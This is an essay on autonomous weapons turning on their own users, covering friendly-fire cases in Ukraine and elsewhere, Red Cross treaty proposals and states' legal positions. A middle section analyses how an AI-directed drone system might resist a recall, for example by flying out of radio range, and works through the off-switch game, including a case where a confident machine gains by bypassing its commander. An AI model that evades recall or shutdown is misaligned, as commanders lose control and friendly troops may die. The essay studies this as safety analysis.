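# Autonomous weapons that could turn on their users: what law and engineering have done to prevent it

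## What it means for a weapon to turn on its users

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples include a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own and a small drone that searches a stretch of front for trucks to attack. The US Defense Department has used nearly the same definition since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. United Nations documents add the word "lethal". Most of the public argument about these weapons concerns civilians, but a narrower worry is that a weapon that selects its own targets may attack its owner's soldiers. Governments, armies, companies and engineers have all taken steps that bear on that danger, and the question is whether any of those steps has worked.

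Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does after activation. An explainer from the Turkish broadcaster A News, published in November 2026, notes that some military drones leave every targeting decision to a human operator, and that some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where. Much of the danger to the user's own side comes from this uncertainty, because troops move, and ground that held only enemies at launch may hold friendly troops twenty minutes later.

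Specialists classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. This category includes the ground robots that Ukraine used in an assault near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. Operators steered them by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships for more than four decades, can work this way because an incoming missile leaves too little time for anyone to approve each burst. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch. Naval mines are the most basic example, though some definitions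 exclude them as too simple. A recent example is an experimental version of Russia's Molniya drone, which seems to have had no antenna that would let an operator call it off.

The most common technology in Ukraine, "last-mile" guidance, falls between these categories. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the final stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. CSIS found that this raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one manufacturer sells the module for $50 to $100. The pilot is in the loop because they chose the target, but they cannot correct a mistake after the link drops.

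### Four ways a weapon can harm its own side

Friendly fire is any attack that hits the attacker's own or allied forces, whatever the cause. How to prevent it depends on the cause. Better target recognition can reduce mistaken attacks and encryption can help keep hackers out, but neither stops a broken trigger from firing the weapon.

A weapon may mistake a friend for an enemy. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a hostile missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Some newer weapons may be less able than the Patriot to tell which side a target is on. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers train self-targeting drones on thousands of images until the software can pick out a category such as "military truck" or "person". Russian and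 Ukrainian troops drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that has learned to find trucks can't necessarily tell which side they belong to.

A weapon can also malfunction, firing when or where it should not without any error in telling friend from enemy. Such malfunctions are also documented, and they can happen without AI. In October 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun ran out of control during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers.

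An enemy may also deceive the weapon or take it over. Milder forms of interference are routine. Ukrainian jamming has badly disrupted satellite-guided weapons, and Ukrainian intelligence says this is why Russia gave one attack drone, the V2U, a camera that compares the ground below with stored pictures, International Business Times reports. Steering an autonomous weapon back at the troops who launched it would go much further. That possibility is mostly inferred from known interference techniques, but it is plausible, and the Pentagon takes it seriously enough to list cyber attack, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure in Directive 3000.09.

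Lastly, a weapon may work as built, without interference, and still pursue its goal against its commander's wishes. This could happen if someone set the goal badly or the system learned a goal that its makers did not intend. A recall order would then be an obstacle to that goal. Such behavior is conjecture for fielded weapons, because nobody has publicly documented a case. The best-known example, a 2023 story about a simulated US drone that killed the operator who was holding it back, turned out to describe a thought experiment.

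Writers often reserve the phrase "loss of control" for that last case, which is too narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires someone who can set and change the goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to cope with disturbances; and agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole. People can lose control when any one of these fails, even if no machine gains it. The paper is not about weapons, but its scheme fits them well. The Patriot battery failed at sensing and deciding, and the South African gun failed at acting. Only the disobedient drone involves a conflict of goals. In each of these cases, a commander who can no longer direct, correct or stop the weapon has lost control of it.

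Directive 3000.09 has a broader term, "unintended engagement", for an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. It covers both the bombing of a school and the strafing of a friendly platoon. The directive's list of causes includes human error, coding errors, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which together cover most cases of misidentification, malfunction and enemy action. The list does not explicitly mention a weapon that resists its commander.

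### Who warned of what

The oldest of the famous warnings came from Norbert Wiener, and it concerns the danger for which there is still the least evidence. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper relied on a modest piece of evidence, checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. If a machine can outplay its maker, the maker cannot foresee all its moves. Because the machine also acts faster than people think, the maker may not understand what it is doing until it has finished.

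Wiener then applied this to war, where learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Programmers would have to train them on war games, because gathering enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. But if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

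That is almost exactly the fourth danger, except that Wiener's machine does not rebel but faithfully carries out wrong instructions. The point about speed also applies to malfunctions and misread radar tracks, because a supervisor with two seconds to react is poor protection against those too. Wiener also touched on the first danger in a 1964 book, asking "where is the friend and where is the enemy?" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019). He worried, mainly on moral grounds, that people would hand that question to a machine without fully understanding how it reached its answer.

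The modern campaign for a ban began on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report asking governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. *Losing Humanity* argued that these weapons would endanger civilians, lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and make it difficult to hold anyone responsible afterwards. It did not base its case on harm to the weapon's own side, though failing to tell a civilian from a fighter is closely related to mistaking friend for enemy. The Pentagon's directive, dated two days later, is the better early source on the technical dangers to a weapon's own users. An international coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, followed in April 2013, and that November 117 states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

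In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), announced at an AI conference on 28 July 2015, AI researchers warned of a global arms race that would turn autonomous weapons into "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords. An early copy hosted by Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in AI and robotics. The letter does not focus on any of the four dangers. The closest it comes is the black market, where an enemy buys such weapons rather than seizing yours in flight. It mentions the owner's soldiers only once, as a point in favour of the weapons, because replacing soldiers with machines reduces "casualties for the owner".

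The Stop Killer Robots campaign still centres on civilians in 2026. Its two main demands are a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a ban on those that humans cannot meaningfully control. The second demand covers soldiers too, because a weapon that nobody can call off threatens whoever is in front of it. In Voice of America's *ООН та МК Червоного Хреста закликали країни обмежити використання роботів-вбивць*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), raises a related concern that increasingly complex AI will make weapons harder for their own operators to understand and predict.

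### What is in use in 2026

Gisel says in the same article that weapons of this kind already exist. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* (2026), an Associated Press story from the same day in August, notes that the UN and the Red Cross have not confirmed their use on the battlefield. Presumably Gisel is referring to defensive guns such as the Phalanx, which have been in service for decades, while the unconfirmed use is of newer weapons that go out and seek targets.

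Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, and it conflicts. The CSIS report found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, only software that helps with navigation, recognition and the final approach. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, published in June 2026, describes a single Ukrainian test two years earlier. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* retells it most fully. A unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar sent out ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them with no link to any operator. Piloted drones later found a truck and a couple of dead Russian soldiers. Nobody has a recording of the attacks, so the claim that the quadcopters killed the soldiers is an inference. It comes from one source, the drone maker Oleksandr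 Kokhanovskyy, who gave a fairly specific account but did not oversee the test. Ukraine forbids fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware, and officials have been discussing with industry whether to relax the rule.

This test is the most telling case on record for the launching side, whatever the drones actually hit. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill whatever they saw in the area, so friendly troops could be protected only by staying out of it. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which draws on the technology site Ars Technica, lists friendly fire and attacks on civilians as risks of the method.

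The evidence about Russian drones is physical. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), following the New York Times, reports that investigators concluded that operators sent the drone towards the station and its software, trained by its makers to recognise propane tanks, chose the target on the last stretch. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up short of the tanks. Specialists who examined wreckage from such drones found an Nvidia minicomputer, no antenna for remote control, and unencrypted code listing the kinds of object to attack. This is much better evidence than an interview, although it comes from one party to the war.

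The public record is thinner for other wars. The Associated Press names the Middle East and Sudan among the conflicts where armies use drones and related technology, but doesn't identify an autonomous attack in either. The Israeli army has used AI to help compile lists of targets in Gaza, as Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) notes, but software that recommends targets to people is not an autonomous weapon. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a drone strike was autonomous, because a video of it looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Unless someone recovers the hardware, only the people who launched the drone know.

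### What would count as effective action

Almost every government and arms maker can point to some principle or procedure, so it helps to set the standard in advance, and four tests seem fair.

- The measure binds. Those who build or use the weapon have to follow it, because of a law, an order, or a feature of the machine that they cannot casually switch off.
- It addresses harm to the weapon's own side. A rule written for civilians can pass if it also protects the troops nearby, as a requirement that someone can always stop the weapon would. A ban on attacking hospitals would not.
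- Somebody can check compliance, preferably somebody other than the user. This is hard for autonomy, because a software update can move a human out of the loop and leave the drone looking exactly as it did before.
- It has reduced accidents.

The last test is the one that matters to soldiers, and it is the hardest to apply because armies do not routinely publish how often their weapons nearly hit their own people. A decade with few reported incidents may reflect good engineering, few weapons in use, or secrecy. A measure can also do well on one test and fail another. A treaty might bind a hundred states without covering friendly fire, and a cheap timer that disarms a lost drone might save lives even though no law requires it.

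## The case that action has failed

Two groups of critics have concluded, for different reasons, that governments have failed to deal with autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Stop Killer Robots campaign and UN Secretary-General António Guterres object that people launch these weapons without knowing what they will hit, and that no treaty says how much control a person must keep. The second group is AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. They worry that a capable enough machine, given a goal, would have a reason to keep people from switching it off.

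### Why the Red Cross wants a treaty

Users cannot be sure what an autonomous weapon will hit because its sensors detect anything that fits a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a type of armoured vehicle, rather than one particular vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its argument on this uncertainty. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful. For an artillery strike, that can mean judging one target at one time, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in its area, for as long as it stays active.

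This is hard because the facts can change between launch and strike. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a lawful target only during that trip. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The ICRC also expects these weapons to be less reliable in war than in peacetime, because of enemy interference and because they may interact with other systems in unforeseen ways.

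The ICRC accepts that existing law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, and it thinks this probably rules out some weapons whose software keeps learning after launch. But the law mainly governs a weapon's effects. The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* acknowledges that existing rules do not always require direct human control of the weapon itself while it operates. No general rule specifies how long a drone may search for targets, how large an area it may cover, or whether anyone must be able to call it back. States also disagree about what limits the general rules imply, and each state reviews its own new weapons, so two armies can approve different weapons under the same law.

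Most autonomous weapons in service are still fairly constrained. Armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. A treaty signed now would mostly turn current practice into law. The ICRC doubts that this practice will last, because armies are investing in swarms and in drones that circle an area until they find a target. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* argues that the risks will be far harder to contain once such weapons are widespread.

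Guterres has called machines that kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", in a United Nations message to a meeting of states in New York. In 2023 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. States had not begun to negotiate one when the two renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. In that statement, which the ICRC published, they wrote that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a treaty in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and rejects any further talks that stop short of negotiation.

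These critics are right that no binding treaty exists. But they argue from how the weapons work rather than from a record of accidents that a treaty would have prevented. They are also concerned mostly with civilians, and with enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

The proposed treaty would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others, a two-tier structure the ICRC first set out in May 2021. Several of the rules would also protect the troops who launch the weapons, although the ICRC did not write them for that purpose.

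| Proposed rule | Tier | Likely effect for the launching side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No weapons whose working and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain | Ban | Large: such a weapon endangers everyone near it |
| No weapons that target people | Ban | Partial: it protects friendly infantry, but not a friendly crew inside a tank |
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Restriction | Little or none: the launching side has tanks and radars too |
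| Limits on duration, area and number of strikes | Restriction | Large: commanders can keep their troops out of a known area for a known time |
| Use only where no civilians are present | Restriction | Little or none |
| A person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it | Restriction | Largest, while the radio link works |
| Failing that, the weapon destroys or disables itself | Restriction | Large for a weapon that has lost its link, but only once the mechanism acts |

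The supervision rule would do most to protect a weapon's own operators because it works whatever caused the mistake. A person who notices in time can call off a drone that has misread a friendly truck or one with a faulty trigger. The ICRC asks for supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where it isn't feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself and, as a backup, a part that runs down for good, such as a battery. The Ukrainian quadcopters that hunted near Bakhmut without any link to an operator would have broken the ban on targeting people. A drone that hunted only tanks without a link could be legal if it had these mechanisms, but friendly tank crews would have to stay out of its way until the mechanisms took effect.

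Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes a similar treaty that would also ban any weapon whose target type, area or duration could change during an operation without human approval. This ban would protect the launching side from a weapon that widened its own mission.

A treaty that only repeated existing law would do much less for these soldiers. The ICRC's position paper quotes the definition of "attacks" in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not obviously cover a strike on one's own platoon. The current UN draft does add requirements for human control, but the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticizes it for omitting both a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Omitting the limit on objects would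 hardly affect a weapon's operators, but omitting the ban matters more, especially to infantry.

### Why a goal could make a weapon resist recall

The AI researchers start from a different place. Suppose a commander orders an AI system that flies several armed drones to destroy the six air-defence radars in a valley by dawn. At three in the morning friendly troops capture two of the radars, and the commander sends a recall. The argument that the system might not come back runs as follows:

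1. The system chooses whatever actions it expects will destroy the most radars by dawn.
2. Its model of the situation includes the possibility of a recall, and it can do something about it, such as flying behind a ridge where the radio does not reach.
3. Drones that return early destroy fewer radars, so a recall lowers the expected result.
4. Nothing else in the system's goals outweighs the lost radars. In particular, obeying a recall does not count for enough.
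5. The system therefore flies behind the ridge.

An AI could resist being shut down even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so researchers call it an "instrumental" goal, one that serves as a means to something else. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, stresses that the harm comes from an AI trying to achieve its goals and does not require malice.

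The safest step in the argument is the claim that recalling a weapon reduces how much of its goal it achieves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this follows logically if the goal takes time to achieve. It holds even if the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is right that randomly chosen goals only bias an agent towards resisting recall and don't guarantee that it will.

The second step, about modelling the recall, is false of most weapons in use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes AI from ordinary machinery by AI's ability to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. A drone program that recognises trucks lacks this ability. General-purpose AI models have it, and some have avoided shutdown in experiments, so the step would become plausible if armies put such models in charge of weapons.

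The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, grants that staying on helps with a wide range of single goals, but notes that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Nobody can infer that the agent will resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has. For example, the commander in the valley might set the goal as "destroy the radars unless recalled".

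Thorstad finds the same gap in philosopher Elliott Thornley's formal version of the argument. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad compares the case with that of a dog that would rather eat something foul off the pavement but drops it when told to. A machine could likewise prefer to carry on until someone tells it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

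The real dispute is whether engineers can reliably build that preference into a machine. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to add it to a machine's goals, but their method could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, describes a more promising approach, which makes the machine uncertain about what its user wants.

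In the model, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. U is the plan's value to the human, and switching off has a value of zero. Acting at once is worth the average of U. If the human judges correctly, they stop the plan whenever U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting at once.

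Suppose the drone system estimates an 80% chance that the enemy still holds the radar, which would make a strike worth +10 to the commander, and a 20% chance that friendly troops now hold it, which would make the strike worth −30. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the system waits, a well-informed commander stops the bad strike, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the system does better by leaving its off switch alone.

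The advantage of waiting for the commander disappears if the system is certain. If a machine is certain that a strike is worth +10, and that its commander wrongly cancels one good strike in twenty, waiting has an expected value of only 9.5, so the machine does better to bypass the commander. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, who should not be given an off switch. A machine with better sensors may classify a tired officer with a jammed video feed as similarly unreliable. The model also has the machine wait for an answer, whereas armies often want autonomy because no answer can get through.

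Some of Thorstad's other objections matter less for weapons. Thorstad argues that a machine resisting shutdown would ruin many of its own goals if it caused human extinction, but killing forty friendly soldiers would not interfere with destroying radars. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad also challenges the inference from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity, but the drones in the valley would only have to stay out of radio range for another hour to do harm.

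### What a treaty could leave untouched

Russell accepts both arguments but treats them separately. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, his campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons began after an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013 and is based on the fear of cheap swarms that pick out people by skin colour or politics. He wrote in the World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) that a treaty was the only known way to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. The danger from swarms comes from people using weapons that work as intended, and a treaty could reduce it without making any machine easier to recall.

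The drone system in the valley could meet nearly every rule in the two-tier proposal. Radars are military by nature, there may be no civilians nearby, the mission ends at dawn, and the commander has a working recall link. But requiring a link cannot stop the drones from moving out of its range. The ICRC could fairly answer that a weapon that evades recall is unpredictable, so the treaty would ban it. However, someone would still have to discover the behaviour before the weapon was used in war. Legal reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so they might never consider a recall that conflicts with a nearly finished mission.

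One part of the treaty would help whatever the system's goals were. A drone stops when its battery runs flat or when a self-destruct timer that the software cannot reach goes off. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, similarly argue that physical weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single rogue machine is closer to an industrial accident than to a global catastrophe. That is reassuring about humanity's survival, but an industrial accident with missiles could still kill the troops beside the launcher.

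Dubber and Lazar are more worried about software that carries out cyberattacks on its own, because it can copy itself and needs no fuel. The proposed treaty would do little about such software, since Stop Killer Robots wants it to cover weapons that apply force to targets detected by sensors. The ICRC's position paper also leaves out software that only advises commanders. That software would fall outside the rules until it began directing strikes without anyone's approval, when it would presumably count as part of an autonomous weapon. Yet planning software and cyber agents are more likely than a small attack drone to have the broad abilities that the shutdown argument requires. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, makes the same distinction, writing that humans will eventually get their way with relatively dumb machines, though it is unclear how much trouble the machines will cause first.

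The researchers' own remedies therefore concern how companies build AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio suggests limiting how far systems can pursue goals on their own. Russell wants developers to prove, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed limit. In The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he suggests people might accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI, and notes that some of the industry's chief executives put the chance closer to one in ten.

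## The case that existing law and military practice are enough

The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye hold that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Any one of them can block a new agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which states discuss these weapons in Geneva, because its 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

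Opponents of a treaty argue that humanitarian law already covers every weapon and that a ban would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. They also argue that autonomy reduces mistakes and keeps soldiers out of danger, and that armies have their own reasons to stop weapons from killing their troops. This last argument matters most for weapons that turn on their users.

### What existing law covers

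Supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they object that its general rules leave too much unsettled. The United States gave the fullest answer in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It reasons that the law places duties on people and states, not on machines, so a drone does not have to judge whether a target is lawful, provided the commander who launches it has good reason to expect lawful results.

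The ICRC worries that a commander must approve in advance strikes that nobody can foresee in detail. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, gives two examples where this is not a problem. The first is a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters compound. Its commander does not need to know which building it will hit, just as an artillery officer shelling the same compound would not. The second is a weapon that attacks only the sources of radio signals that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not. This reasoning is sound where everything the weapon can hit is a lawful target, but it helps less with a drone that searches a road for trucks, since a civilian truck may be a lawful target for only an hour.

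For harder cases, the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, have proposed a more detailed reading of the law. Under their draft, a soldier may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. In 2024 the United States wanted states to finish this work before deciding whether the law had gaps. By November 2026 it was proposing five years of drafting non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

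The four governments disagree about human control. The United States prefers to speak of human judgment, because an operator who approves every strike by reflex has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. It also cites a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the system carries out the pilot's intention to avoid a crash.

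Israel goes further in its 2024 submission. It argues that no rule of international law requires human control, and that humanitarian law does not require predictability or reliability either, though they may help an army obey that law.

Russia accepted in 2024 that control is an important restraint and that someone should be able to deactivate a weapon, but insisted that each state choose its own methods. It would let an "upper-level control system" intervene in place of a human operator. Russia also defines lethal autonomous weapons as working "without any involvement of the operator", which seems to exclude a drone with a working recall link. It opposes any common procedure for legal reviews of new weapons and notes that states have no duty to publish the results, so outsiders would have to rely on Russia's word that its controls exist.

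Türkiye is more concerned with its own obligations and its arms industry. It has told a UN committee that existing law should be sufficient, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye would accept the Geneva experts' text only if it created no new duties, did not serve as a step towards a binding treaty, and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye has never joined Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to review new weapons, and did not want to take on that protocol's duties by another route. Its claim that existing law is enough is hard to reconcile with its 2025 *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*, in which it concedes that responsibility "could be uncertain" when a military AI system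 makes a mistake and suggests clarifying it in national and international law.

The rules these governments cite mainly protect civilians. Even if the governments are right about the law, a general whose drones destroy a friendly platoon may not have broken any of those rules.

### Fewer mistakes and fewer soldiers in danger

The simplest way to protect soldiers is to send a machine instead. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, describes how the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew of an American F-15E fighter that Iran shot down on 2 April 2026. The loss of a drone would not have required such a rescue. Israel's 2019 statement, *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, lists "reduced risk to combatants" among the possible advantages of autonomous weapons.

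Autonomy might also reduce mistakes. The United States argues that software can combine data from several sensors to identify targets more accurately, and that better information lets commanders wait longer before they fire. The extra time could save friendly troops as well as civilians. Automatic logs could help investigators find out what went wrong. Russia adds that machines avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by their "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". It is odd to count moral attitudes as a source of error, since they may be why a soldier holds fire.

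Human soldiers also kill their comrades by mistake, so the fair test is whether a machine would do it less often in the same conditions. The United States cites a long record of service instead of accident rates. It writes that the Phalanx gun and Aegis, a naval air-defence system, have operated "for decades without controversy", and that armies have used the Patriot missile system "without legal controversy". Yet Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft, as the United States acknowledged in its 2018 paper. This record is weak evidence about friendly fire, because a weapon can kill its own side's pilots without raising legal controversy.

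### Why armies want weapons they can control

An army whose weapon attacks its own troops immediately loses soldiers it trained and needs, so it has a reason to prevent such attacks whether or not a treaty requires it to. The 2018 US paper comes close to making this argument when it describes the main task as making sure that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders". By that standard, a weapon that hits friendly forces has failed as badly as one that hits civilians.

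The standard also covers changes after launch. The United States counts an attack on an authorised target as unintended if the facts have since changed significantly, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The same would apply if friendly troops captured a radar after a drone had set out to destroy it.

An army may also be better placed than diplomats to fix such problems. It can investigate its own accidents and collect reports of near misses that it would never publish. The United States says studies of accidents such as the Patriot shoot-downs showed that operator error often causes these failures and that better training could prevent them. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires training, as well as realistic testing and clear controls for switching a weapon off. An army can revise these requirements as the technology changes, whereas the United States expects international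 standards to become obsolete soon after states agree on them.

Some evidence suggests that the motive is real. Russia's list of safeguards resembles the American one: realistic tests, trained operators, protection against unauthorised access, and a command that ends the mission in an emergency. The two rival armies arrived at similar precautions without a treaty. But both lists appear in papers written for diplomats, so they are weaker evidence of what troops do than of what the two governments know they should do.

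Ukraine offers stronger evidence. Its battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it grew with the needs of units at the front, gaining tools that keep friendly drones out of each other's way and help identify friend and foe. No treaty required these tools. Delta is not a weapon, but it shows that soldiers will push for protection against friendly fire when they have a say in the design.

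This motive protects soldiers better than it protects civilians. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, describes Russian drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming and keeps the operator in control throughout the flight. Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. In 2025, short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine and injured 3,288, a 120% rise in total civilian casualties from the year before. Mako rightly concludes that technical safeguards do not make an army obey the law. But the cable also lets a pilot steer away from his own side's trenches, and even a pilot willing to murder civilians has a strong reason to do that.

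The larger difficulty is that militaries may want safe weapons without knowing how to build them. The US Army learned from the Patriot shoot-downs only after they had happened. Self-interest protects best against faults that are common, visible and cheap to fix. It protects less against a rare malfunction, an enemy trick nobody has seen before, or an AI system that behaves well in every test but ignores a recall in battle.

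### When speed matters more than safety

Armies also want to win, and a rival's progress can make caution look like a disadvantage. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Its proposal is fairly careful: the United States should respond with experiments in training and exercises. CSIS is less clear about the urgency, saying in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already doing so. An army that believed the second statement would be tempted to skip some testing.

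Critics see signs of this in Washington. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 prioritises faster adoption of AI, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the memo "apparently" dropped a requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Faster adoption does not necessarily mean worse testing, but it gives programme managers a reason to treat a long test as a delay.

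A commander may also have good reasons to accept some friendly fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brigade is losing 20 soldiers a week. With a new self-targeting drone, it would lose 8 a week to the enemy, but the drone would kill another 2. Engineers need six weeks to fix the fault. In that time the brigade would lose 120 soldiers if it waited for the fix, or 60 if it used the drone at once, with 12 of those 60 killed by friendly fire.

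A commander who cared only about the brigade's soldiers would use the faulty drone, and a treaty that forced the brigade to wait would lead to 60 more deaths. This is a serious point in favour of leaving the decision to armies. It also means that a self-interested army would accept some friendly fire if the benefit were worth it. But the calculation depends on knowing that the drone will kill two friendly soldiers a week. If the true figure is 12, the brigade gains nothing, and an army that fields the weapon early may have skipped the tests it needed to find that out. The legal reading proposed by the United States and its allies would not necessarily prevent this, because it treats urgency as one possible justification for relying on a weapon.

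Ministers, generals and manufacturers often decide when a weapon is ready, while the infantry near the target bear most of the risk and cannot easily refuse it. The gap can be wider in a coalition, as when an American Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003 and killed its British crew. The people at risk do have some influence, because commanders who fight alongside their troops share more of the danger, and an army that repeatedly kills its own soldiers will have trouble with morale. That influence is probably weakest when a government buys a finished weapon from a company and issues it to the unit.

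### Would a ban restrain only the scrupulous?

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, argued for more military AI and against a ban on autonomous weapons, warning that authoritarian states "will not be constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as American forces (quoted in Gizmodo, *U.S. Opposes Autonomous Weapons Ban, Cites 'What About China' Argument*). Breaking Defense (2023) described the State Department's position similarly, as a fear that a treaty would hamper the countries that complied with it. In November 2026 the United States added in a paper that non-binding rules are quicker to update and avoid creating a separate legal regime for states that ratify a treaty, according to Newsweek.

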